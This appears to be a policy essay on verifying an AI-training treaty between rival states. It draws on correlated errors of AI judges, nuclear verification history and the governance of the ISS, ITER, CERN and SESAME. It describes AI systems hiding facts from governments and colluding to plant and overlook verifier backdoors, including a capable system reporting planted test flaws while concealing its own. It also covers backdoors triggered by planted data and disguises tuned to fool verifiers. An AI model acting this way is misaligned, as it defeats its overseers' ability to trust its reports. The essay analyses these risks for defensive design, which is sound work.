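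But B would not pick a disguise at random, because it can privately test disguises on its own verifier until one works. If the two verifiers' misses are unrelated, a disguise that fools B's verifier has a 10% chance of fooling A's. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 55%. If B then uses that disguise for the whole run, A's verifier may miss every record.

B's chance of being caught then falls from 90% to 45%. To deter B, B's loss from exposure must now be more than 2.2 times its gain from cheating, up from 1.1 times.

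In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as engineers had hoped. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They all worked from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

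Twenty-three of the programs gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and an initial analysis found that every shared fault occurred in programs from both universities. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

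Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of program, and theirs were short, at most about 1,000 lines. They concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Using multiple versions is attracting interest again because language models have made them cheap to write, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

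Language models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

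Two studies from 2026 tested models as judges, which is closer to a verifier's job. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. However, many of the 51 pairs were ambiguous. People had also disagreed about them, and Kohli counted the majority view among 100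 people as correct.

These results are stronger evidence against majority voting than against Cankaya's design. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If any dissent starts an investigation, a violation goes undetected only when every verifier misses it, which is much rarer than a wrong majority.

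Using separately built verifiers means a great many investigations. Kohli's nine models all agreed on only 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and when they did agree, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Two or three verifiers would agree more often than nine, and job records may be clearer than ambiguous sentences. But the more independent the verifiers are, the more often they will disagree about honest records, and each disagreement also uses up some of the fault budget.

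Pairing a strong model with a weak one involves the same tension. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The small models were right about 66% of the time. If these error rates were miss rates, a strong and a weak verifier together would miss about 3.6% of violations, compared with 4.8% for two strong ones. But if the weak verifier were equally unreliable on honest records, it would wrongly flag about a third of them, and the states would spend their time investigating false alarms.

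### Are American and Chinese models different enough?

Nobody has published a test of American and Chinese verifiers on treaty evidence. In Kohli's study of nine models, country of origin was a poor guide to whose errors would overlap. The errors of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, overlapped with those of the rest of the panel about as much as any model's. Their correlation with the errors of Mistral Large 3, a French model, was 0.56, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, also Chinese, had less error overlap with the panel and was the most accurate of the nine.

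Shared training material is one likely cause. Large models learn much of what they know from the same public text, and some are also trained on other models' outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent American developers are, in turn, building products on Chinese open models.

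The models may share habits of judgement as well as factual errors. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared how ten Chinese models, ten American models and thousands of people in both countries answered two surveys of moral values. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese reduced the skew only slightly. Two verifiers with similar values might agree too readily about whether a use of AI is forbidden. Beijing might also object that its own verifier judged by American standards.

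Other evidence suggests that American and Chinese models make different mistakes. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) asked models to pick the English expression closest to a Chinese internet slang term. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong, they most often chose expressions with a similar purpose but a different meaning or tone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max were more likely to choose a literal translation. Differences like these could help with checking job records that contain Chinese comments or names, but they are weak evidence about whether both models would detect a disguised training run.

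State B could train its verifier without any American output, and state A could train its own without any output from state B's models. This would probably help only partly, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, even after accounting for the company that made them and their design. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause of shared errors. A third party's verifier might also add little, since the strongest models come from the United States and China and the third party would probably start from one of them. Hossain and colleagues estimated that their three leading models together provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

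The states could instead choose verifiers for their differences. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a file-compression program could shrink their answers together, which reveals patterns that the answers share. A measure of shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, so the method reduces shared errors without removing them. A and B could also give their verifiers different evidence. For example, one could read the code while the other uses only power and temperature readings. A disguise would then have to work against both kinds of evidence.

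They could also measure how often both verifiers miss the same violation before relying on the pair. Engineers from both states would stage mock violations in a test facility and count the joint misses. The 3/*n* rule applies here too, so 300 mock violations without a joint miss would put the joint miss rate below about 1%. That figure would hold only for the kinds of disguise the engineers had staged, and B would have a strong reason to keep its best disguises out of the test.

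## Building one verifier together

Two separately built verifiers will disagree about some honest records, and every disagreement needs an investigation. If states A and B built a single verifier together, they would get one verdict on each record. They would also lose the check that a second verifier provides, so one backdoor could hide every violation. Each state would have to watch the other closely during construction. Nobody is known to have done this with an AI system, but the necessary steps are fairly clear.

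### From specification to signature

A and B would first agree on what the verifier reads, which rules it applies and what it may output. Britain and Norway, which spent years designing a radiation detector together, concluded that a joint specification should cover the data collected, the analysis, and all the hardware and software (Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015)). A specification for an AI treaty would also have to define a training run, including whether adjusting an existing model for a new customer counts as one.

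The verifier then needs to learn from job records labelled compliant or non-compliant. Each state would contribute some and inspect the other's. But B's real records would expose its methods, and A would rather not reveal which disguises it can already detect. They would probably stage jobs in a test facility and use only examples whose labels both accept.

A capable verifier must also learn language and programming from perhaps 10 trillion word fragments of general text. One person would need about 60 million working days to read that much, so other AI systems would inspect most of it. The two states could avoid this work by starting from a finished model, but their verifier would inherit whatever that model's makers had put into it.

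Once both states have approved the data and the training code, they record a hash commitment to each. Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights. If B chose these numbers, it could privately try thousands of sets and pick one that produces a verifier unable to detect the disguise it prefers. To prevent this, each state picks a secret number and gives the other a hash commitment to it. They then reveal both numbers and use the sum to generate the random numbers, so neither state can control them.

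The training could take place in the mutually verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, with engineers from both states present. Every hour or so the machines would save a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, and both states would record its hash. Afterwards each state could rerun the training from one checkpoint on its own machines and check whether the result matches the next.

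Each state also prepares a secret test and commits to it before training ends. If B knew A's test in advance, it could design a backdoor that the test would miss. Harack and colleagues list transparent infrastructure with secret test content among their best practices. If the verifier passes both tests, each state signs the hash of the final weights with its own key, and the audit environment accepts only a file with both signatures. Any later retraining would have to go through the same process.

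### What a repeated training run proves

Training is a long calculation that gives exactly the same weights if the data, code, random numbers and order of arithmetic are the same. The states have to fix everything that affects rounding, as they would when re-running a job. Otherwise small differences would grow from one step to the next, and A could not tell them from tampering. If the calculation repeats exactly, A only has to compare two hashes.

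Random sampling works less well here than it does for job records. A forbidden training run leaves traces in many records, but B might need to alter the verifier's weights only once. If the training is divided into *N* stretches and A re-runs *k* of them at random, A catches a single alteration with probability *k*/*N*. Re-running 50 stretches out of 1,000 would leave B a 95% chance of escaping detection.

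Each state should therefore repeat the whole run, and probably has enough computing power to do so. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each word fragment. A verifier with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments, would need 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run would take about 4.2 million chip-hours, or less than two days in a data centre the size of B's.

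A complete match proves that the weights came from the declared data and code, but not that the data are harmless. Suppose B contributes 300 staged records of honest jobs, all containing the same odd sequence of job names. A correctly agrees that the records are compliant. The verifier may still learn to treat the sequence as a sign of compliance, and B can later put that sequence in the records of a forbidden run. When A repeats the training, it gets the same flawed verifier, so the hashes match.

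*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), draws a similar distinction between confirming that a model was trained on a particular dataset and finding out what that dataset contains.

Because the training is repeatable, A can also look for the flaw by training a second verifier without B's examples, keeping everything else the same, and studying the records on which the two verifiers disagree. But this helps only if some of those records contain the trigger, and cryptographers have described backdoors that no practical test can find.

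### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once tested verification equipment together on real nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces these accusations to a poor correction for geology. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion of the same size elsewhere can look much larger. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. US officials began correcting their estimates of Soviet tests in 1977, but by only about half as much as the seismic data suggested.

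In August 1988 Soviet scientists went to Nevada to help measure an American nuclear explosion, and on 14 September American scientists helped measure a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The United States wanted to demonstrate its preferred method, CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. On the day of the second test, the US government announced that the experiments had shown the method to be effective (Reagan Library, 1988).

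The Nevada results were awkward for Washington. CORRTEX measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been an American violation of the treaty. The Soviet Union's distant seismic stations, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. CORRTEX had a claimed error of up to 30%, so its reading was compatible with 140 kilotons. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty.

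Negotiators later completed detailed verification protocols, and the US Senate unanimously approved ratification on 25 September 1990. The experiment helped even though the two countries had not built anything together. Each could test its own instruments on the same explosion and see how far the results differed. A and B could do something similar by staging mock violations before they design a verifier.

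van der Vink and Paine also describe how joint technical work can delay an agreement. CORRTEX needs a hole next to the bomb, so it is useless for detecting secret tests under a complete ban. A former Pentagon official said in 1988 that some people in government valued the method for exactly this reason, since discussing it used up time. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the article openly favours a complete test ban, but the official's remark supports its case. A state that doesn't want an AI agreement could likewise insist on years of joint research first.

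### Devices that show only a red or green light

To confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead, inspectors could measure its radiation, but the full measurements might reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements, compares them with an agreed threshold and shows only pass or fail. An audit environment would do much the same for AI records.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to develop a system of this kind for material from dismantled weapons. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the two countries wanted to place classified forms of the material under permanent international monitoring. Experts from all three parties provisionally agreed on the requirements for a device that would examine plutonium by measuring its neutrons and gamma rays. They had to calibrate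 it with unclassified samples, which might be quite different from the plutonium it would later measure. An AI verifier trained on staged jobs would have the same weakness.

The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons. Shea, who led the IAEA's work on it, recalls that new governments in both countries decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists kept working on the device and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

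Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) reports that each country built its own prototype from a joint design. A germanium detector recorded gamma rays, and software checked whether they matched the declared material. The device then showed a green or red light and deleted the data.

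In June 2009 both prototypes worked in an exercise at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, where radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The partners moved on to real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in autumn 2012, then improved the analysis and tested it on standard samples in 2014. By then the device could check whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium exceeded a threshold. They also wrote the software in both an ordinary programming language and a low-level language closer to machine instructions, to find out which version inspectors could check more easily.

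In 2015 the two countries still called the device a research tool and warned that using it in a real inspection would be challenging. They are close allies, and their question was much simpler than whether a data centre is secretly training a model.

### Why the electronics never won acceptance

Engineers have long tried to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust. They have produced prototypes, but no widely accepted information barrier. Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that engineers struggled to show that a complex device contained no hidden switch or secret way of passing on information.

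The host fears theft and the inspectors fear a rigged result, as they would with an AI verifier. Glaser says in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that an owner who also builds the machine and controls the inspection environment "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

Britain and Norway tried to get round this with interchangeable modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could choose modules and take them away to examine. Afterwards they could examine every part except the one that had processed the data, since it might still hold secrets. But that was the part where a hidden switch would most help a cheating host.

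Secrecy about the surroundings also caused problems. In a December 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, the Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and no details of how the warhead containers were made. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the inspectors so could not judge whether the seals were sound or whether the host could fool the detector. Similarly, an inspecting state would need to know a fair amount about B's data centre before it could rely on even a perfect AI verifier there.

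AI weights are easier to check than electronics in one way, because two files with the same hash are practically certain to be identical, whereas two chips of the same design can differ invisibly. A can therefore study its own copy of the verifier for as long as it likes. But engineers can trace the circuits of a simple enough chip, which is why Kütt and Glaser turned to a processor from the 1970s, while nobody can trace a large model's behaviour through billions of weights. The verifier would also have to run on chips, which would themselves need checking.

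### A Chinese AI that inspects warheads

In April 2025 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a design for an AI system that distinguishes real warheads from fakes. They criticise information barriers for relying on complex electronics that could hide a backdoor. They also want to avoid comparing each warhead with a reference warhead, because inspectors cannot be sure the reference is genuine and the host cannot be sure the comparison won't leak secrets.

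The equipment fires neutrons at the warhead, splitting some of its uranium-235, which releases more neutrons. The neutrons then pass through a polyethylene plate with 400 holes, 60% of them filled with rods. The plate scatters the neutrons and scrambles the warhead's outline. Behind it, 1,024 non-electronic detectors form bubbles when fast neutrons hit them. A neural network uses the bubble counts to determine whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction.

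Lyu and colleagues trained the network on computer simulations. One simulated warhead followed a simplified public model with 12 kilograms of uranium, about 96% of it uranium-235. One type of fake had its uranium-235 share reduced to 49%, and a second type was missing 4 kilograms of uranium. They also simulated loose pieces with the same amount and enrichment of uranium as a real warhead. The network was supposed to pass these, since it should respond to the material and ignore the shape.

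The paper reports that the network told real warheads from fakes well, but gives no accuracy rate or number of samples. In its examples of simulated readings, the fakes produced visibly fewer neutrons. A newspaper account, The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, mentions millions of virtual components and "extremely high accuracy", but the paper gives no figure for either. Nobody tested the network on a physical warhead. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (Turturica and Iancu, 2023) had already proposed using neural networks to verify warheads.

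The polyethylene plate and bubble detectors leave little room for hidden electronics, but the neural network could still contain a backdoor. Under the Chinese plan, the host secretly arranges the rods before each measurement. If the host had also trained the network alone, it could have built in a backdoor that passes any object measured through one particular arrangement. With 240 of the 400 holes filled, there are more than 10¹¹⁵ arrangements, so inspectors would almost certainly never find that arrangement by testing.

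Lyu and colleagues propose that both states run the simulations, train the network together and seal the finished program. This closely resembles joint development of an AI verifier for data centres, but is probably easier to carry out. Both states know the physics of neutrons and can generate the training examples themselves, whereas no comparable equations describe how a government would disguise a training run.

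### What rivals risk by working together

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They conclude that cooperating on verification research or shared protocols is less difficult than building common infrastructure or testing models together. For instance, a method for confirming how much computing a training run used would probably not make anyone's models more capable.

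They warn that a state could slip "verification backdoors" into a jointly developed system. As a remedy, they suggest developing the system in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. They also worry that hardware checks could require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips, and that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security.

Their favourable verdict applies better to narrow checks than to a verifier that can recognise disguised training. To build such a verifier, engineers from A and B would have to discuss how to train advanced models and how someone might hide that training. The state with the weaker AI industry would learn more from these discussions, and both would learn what the verifier looks for. The engineers could reveal less by using only published training methods in their examples, but the verifier might then miss newer methods.

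Cooperation could start with something less ambitious. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A and B might first build a small program that checks chip counts and power readings, and use it to practise joint training and signing. American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Official cooperation is harder, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the government talks as vulnerable to suspicion over intent, access and verification.

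### When AI systems design the verifier

AI systems would probably write most of the verifier's code, search its training data for planted material and draft many of the tests. Joint development can protect A and B from each other, but only if each state's AI systems work for that state.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, the leading American and Chinese AI systems secretly have aims of their own. They negotiate a peace treaty between their governments and design a common successor, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will enforce it. Consensus-1 instead serves a bargain between the two AIs.

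The same thing could happen with a treaty verifier. A's AI plants a pattern in the training data that creates a backdoor, and B's AI recognizes the pattern but reports no problem. Both states repeat the training and get matching hashes. Each government is reassured because its own AI has approved the rival's work, but neither knows about the backdoor.

The scenario is fiction, and this sort of collusion requires a lot. Both AIs would need aims that conflict with their governments' aims, and each would have to recognise the other as a partner. They would also have to coordinate without people noticing, though this may be the easiest part, since they would be exchanging code, data and comments all day. The two AIs are more likely to share a blind spot than to collude.

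The states could have people write the most important code and choose the examples that teach the verifier the treaty's rules. They could have older, weaker AI models review the work. These models would miss more flaws but might be less able to collude. The states could also plant known flaws in the data and see which AI systems report them. If a strong system kept missing flaws that a weak one found, the states would have reason to distrust the strong one. However, a capable system might recognise the planted flaws as a test and report all of them but none of the flaws it had added itself.

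## How rivals govern the International Space Station, ITER and CERN

If A and B built a verifier together, they would have to own it, pay for it and agree on changes to it for many years. Rival states already do this with large scientific facilities. The United States and Russia run the International Space Station with Europe, Japan and Canada. The United States, Russia, China and India all belong to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, worked with Russian institutes for decades but ended that cooperation in 2024. Israel and Iran are both members of SESAME, a research centre in Jordan.

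### Who controls the space station

Each partner in the International Space Station owns the modules it provides and keeps legal jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals on board. If an American invents something in a Russian module, patent law treats the invention as made in Russia. The partners agreed to these rules in 1998, in an agreement reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999).

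Each partner in the International Space Station pays for its own modules and a share of the common running costs. The partners try to trade services instead of money. For example, a partner that supplies basic resources for the whole station gets a fixed share of the laboratories in return, and it can barter or sell that share. Each government's promise to pay depends on its legislature providing the funds.

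NASA manages the International Space Station as a whole, but it can't simply give Russia orders. The *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), a memorandum between NASA and the Russian Space Agency (now Roscosmos), describes a coordination board of all five partners that is supposed to decide by consensus. If the board can't agree in time, its NASA chair may decide. A partner that objects can ask for consultations, and it doesn't have to carry out the decision on its own modules until these settle the matter. The chair can't decide disputes that are mainly political, which go to consultation only. If consultations fail, the governments may agree on mediation or arbitration, but they don't have to.

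The two agencies also sit on each other's boards for controlling design changes, so each learns of the other's plans early, even when it cannot veto them.

The space station partners normally share whatever information they need to connect modules and keep the crew safe. They can mark more detailed designs for restricted use, and no partner has to hand over classified data or break its own export laws. A partner that leaves must keep protecting the data it received. A and B could divide information the same way. B would explain how A's equipment connects to B's data centre, but not how B's models work.

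### Two halves that depend on each other

Neither the Russian nor the American half of the station could easily operate alone. Thin air drags on the station and slowly lowers its orbit. Under the memorandum, Russia helps raise the orbit and control the station's orientation, and delivers fuel for both. The American side supplies much of the electricity that the Russian side uses, and its gyroscopes hold the station steady most of the time.

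Mutual dependence lasts only until one partner builds a replacement for what the other provides, and the United States now relies less on Russia to run the International Space Station. After NASA retired the space shuttle in 2011, its astronauts could reach the station only on Russian Soyuz capsules, until SpaceX began carrying them in 2020. American cargo ships have also raised the station's orbit since 2022.

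Any partner may leave the International Space Station with one year's written notice. In July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the head of Roscosmos said that Russia would leave after 2024. Russia stayed and later committed to 2028. In July 2026 Roscosmos announced an extension through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). A Russian deputy prime minister's office said the two countries had worked out a joint programme to wind down flights in late 2030.

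That date may slip again. *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* (Turner, 2026) described plans by NASA and Congress to keep the station going until at least 2032. *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı* (Anadolu Ajansı) reported that Russia said in October it was discussing an extension to 2032 with its partners, and that Russia and the United States would keep carrying each other's crew members until 2030.

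Canada accepted stricter exit terms than Russia did. If Canada withdraws, it must give the United States the hardware, drawings, software and spare parts needed to keep the Canadian equipment working, and the United States must compensate Canada for any equipment it takes over. A and B could both accept similar terms, so that neither could disable the verifier by withdrawing and keeping the documentation.

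### The air leak of June 2026

A tunnel in Russia's Zvezda module has leaked air through cracks since 2019, according to NASA. For years the crew managed the leak with sealant and kept the tunnel closed except when moving cargo, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment* (2026). In early June 2026 the leak doubled to about two pounds of air a day. Roscosmos planned to saw through a load-bearing bracket as part of a repair, which NASA feared could damage the structure, according to The News International's *International Space Station leak crisis* (2026).

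Zvezda belongs to Russia, so NASA could object to the work but had no way to stop it. On 5 June, NASA ordered five crew members, one a Russian, into a docked SpaceX capsule to prepare for evacuation. They stayed there for about two hours, according to South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026). Roscosmos said the crew was in no immediate danger. A NASA official told reporters that the agency had threatened this step "to send a message to the world that we disagreed", and that the Russians didn't care.

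Roscosmos paused the structural work that day while engineers assessed more measurements, and the crew returned to normal duties, according to The Watchers' *NASA ends ISS safe haven procedure after Roscosmos pauses Zvezda tunnel repairs* (2026). It isn't clear whether NASA's protest contributed to the pause.

A would be in NASA's position if B wanted to open the audit environment for an urgent repair. A could withdraw its staff and publicly explain why, but it could not physically prevent the work. The protest would put some pressure on B if B wanted the inspections to continue, but very little if B was looking for a way to end them.

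### Why China is not a partner

US law keeps China off the space station. Since 2011 Congress has used spending laws to bar NASA from working bilaterally with China unless Congress authorises the work or NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that it poses no risk to security, a rule known as the Wolf Amendment. The station agreement also requires all the partners to consent before a non-partner can use a laboratory module, so the United States could block a Russian or European invitation to China. China has instead run its own crewed station since 2021, as *Politics of the International Space Station* notes.

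The Wolf Amendment also covers the White House science office, which Michael Kratsios directs. That office would probably need an exemption before it could develop a verifier with China. The amendment does not cover the Department of Energy, which is one reason American and Chinese engineers can work together on ITER. So it could matter a good deal which American agency works on an AI verifier.

### ITER and its seven members

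ITER's members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community. Unlike the space station, ITER has its own organisation, which can hold property, sign contracts and obtain licences. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) sets out how it works.

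According to Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*, Europe pays almost half of ITER's construction cost and the other six members split the rest equally. That comes to roughly 9% each. Members contribute mostly in kind, by having their own industries build particular components to an agreed specification and ship them to France, where engineers assemble them. This keeps the money at home and gives each member experience of building fusion hardware, but one member's late or faulty part can hold up everyone else. In 2022 ITER announced defects in sections of the reactor vessel and its heat shields, and the repairs contributed to years of delay.

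Russia kept contributing in kind to ITER after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A large Russian-built magnet reached the site in February 2023, and Russia remains a member.

Each ITER member appoints representatives to a council, which must agree unanimously on the most important decisions, such as choosing the director-general, setting the total budget, changing the cost shares and admitting new members. On most other matters the members try to reach consensus, and if they can't, they vote, with votes weighted by contribution. Europe, as host, must also agree to any decision on safety, licensing or environmental protection.

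A member that develops something for ITER must grant the others a free, irrevocable licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research, but the agreement doesn't oblige any member to break its own export controls. Every two years, the ITER council also appoints an independent assessor, with full access to staff and records, to judge how well the organisation is managed. A and B could appoint a similar assessor to examine the verifier's finances and procedures without giving the assessor access to the evidence the verifier reads.

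France has particular leverage because the reactor is in France and must comply with French nuclear safety law. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator stopped ITER from starting to weld the reactor vessel together, citing unresolved questions about radiation shielding and other matters. The regulator had good reasons, and there is no suggestion that France was seeking an advantage over the other members, but a host that wanted one could use similar powers.

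### Leaving ITER, and staying past 2042

Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), no member could give notice of withdrawal during the agreement's first ten years, and Europe, as host, can never withdraw. A University of Oslo copy gives 24 October 2007 as the date the agreement entered into force, so the other six members have been free to leave since October 2017, but none has. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, so leaving takes between one and two years. The departing member still owes its full share of the construction cost and, if it leaves once the reactor is running, its share of the cost of dismantling the reactor.

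These terms make leaving expensive, but they don't guarantee that members will pay. Two months after the agreement entered into force, the US Congress provided only about $11 million of the $160 million the government had requested for ITER that year. The United States had left an earlier phase of the project in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003, which may help explain why the other members wanted strict terms.

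ITER is far behind schedule. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to start operating in 2016 and to cost €5 billion to build, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. Under a plan that ITER's managers presented in 2024, research starts in 2034, and experiments start in 2039 with deuterium and tritium, the fuel needed for large amounts of fusion power. As of late 2026 the reactor is still under construction.

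The delay has created a legal problem. The agreement lasts 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves up to the last five for shutting the reactor down. The members would therefore have hardly any time for the experiments that most justify the project. They can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but only if they decide unanimously by October 2036, six years before it expires. Any member could therefore demand concessions in return for its vote.

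An agreement on a shared verifier could have the same problem. If it expired on a fixed date unless both states renewed it, the state that cared less about inspections could set the terms of renewal.

### CERN's break with Russia

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, less than ten years after many of them had fought each other. Slovenia became its 25th member in June 2025. Each member has one vote on the governing council, and a simple majority settles most questions. Contributions depend on national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the members' total but has the same vote as Slovenia. CERN itself owns its accelerators, which lie on both sides of the border between France and Switzerland. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

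CERN's convention barred members from withdrawing for the first seven years. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain rejoined in 1983. CERN managed without them because it didn't rely on any one member for an essential part of its machinery.

Russia was never a member of CERN, but it had observer status, and its institutes helped build the accelerators and detectors. CERN's council suspended that status in March 2022 and later decided not to renew Russia's cooperation agreement, which ended on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to CERN. The agreement had a fixed term, so CERN could let it lapse without breaking it.

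However, the council kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation in Dubna, near Moscow, so scientists employed there could continue working with CERN. Russia hosts the institute and pays most of its budget, and Ukraine objected to the decision. An international body can thus preserve some technical contact after governments cut direct ties, although critics can reasonably say that it also gives the excluded state a way to regain access.

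CERN's experiments continued after Russia left. CERN planned to shut down its main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, in mid-2026 for an upgrade lasting until 2030, and other members have had to take over work that Russian institutes had promised. A departure would do more damage to a verifier shared by two states, because once B had left, A would have no evidence from B's data centre to examine.

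### SESAME, where members are open enemies

SESAME, which opened near Amman in 2017, is a synchrotron, a machine that speeds up electrons until they give off intense light. Scientists use the light to study materials, proteins and archaeological finds. SESAME's members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Turkey does not recognise Cyprus.

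The founders of SESAME, a synchrotron laboratory in Jordan, copied CERN's rules, including its council of member states. They kept the cost down by reusing equipment from a German synchrotron that was due to close. The European Union later paid for new magnets, which CERN helped to supply. Jordan provided the site and had diplomatic relations with all the other founding members, so scientists from every member state could travel there.

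In 2010 bombs in Tehran killed Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, two Iranian physicists who had taken part in SESAME. Iran blamed Israel but stayed in the project. International sanctions have since made it hard for Iran to pay its membership fees. Israel and Iran both remained members after their twelve-day war in June 2025.

SESAME is the best evidence here that enemies can share a machine, but it holds no military secrets, and no member depends on it for security. A member could lose all access without much harm. The killings also suggest that a verifier's engineers might become targets for intelligence agencies, since they would know far more sensitive things than the physicists at SESAME.

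### What A and B could borrow

The space station's divided ownership fits the separately built verifiers best. In Cankaya's design, A's computer cluster sits inside B's data centre. The agreement could treat this cluster like a space station module. It would remain A's property under A's jurisdiction, and B would have no right to seize or open it. B would have the same rights over its cluster in A's data centre. B could still seize or open A's cluster, but that would openly violate the agreement, which other governments could judge more easily than a disputed verdict.

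A single jointly trained verifier is closer to ITER. It would need an organisation to hold the contracts and employ staff, and a council that decides important matters unanimously. With only two members, though, weighted voting would lead to either deadlock or permanent control by the bigger contributor. On the space station, the American chair decides when consensus fails, but B would not accept A having the same power.

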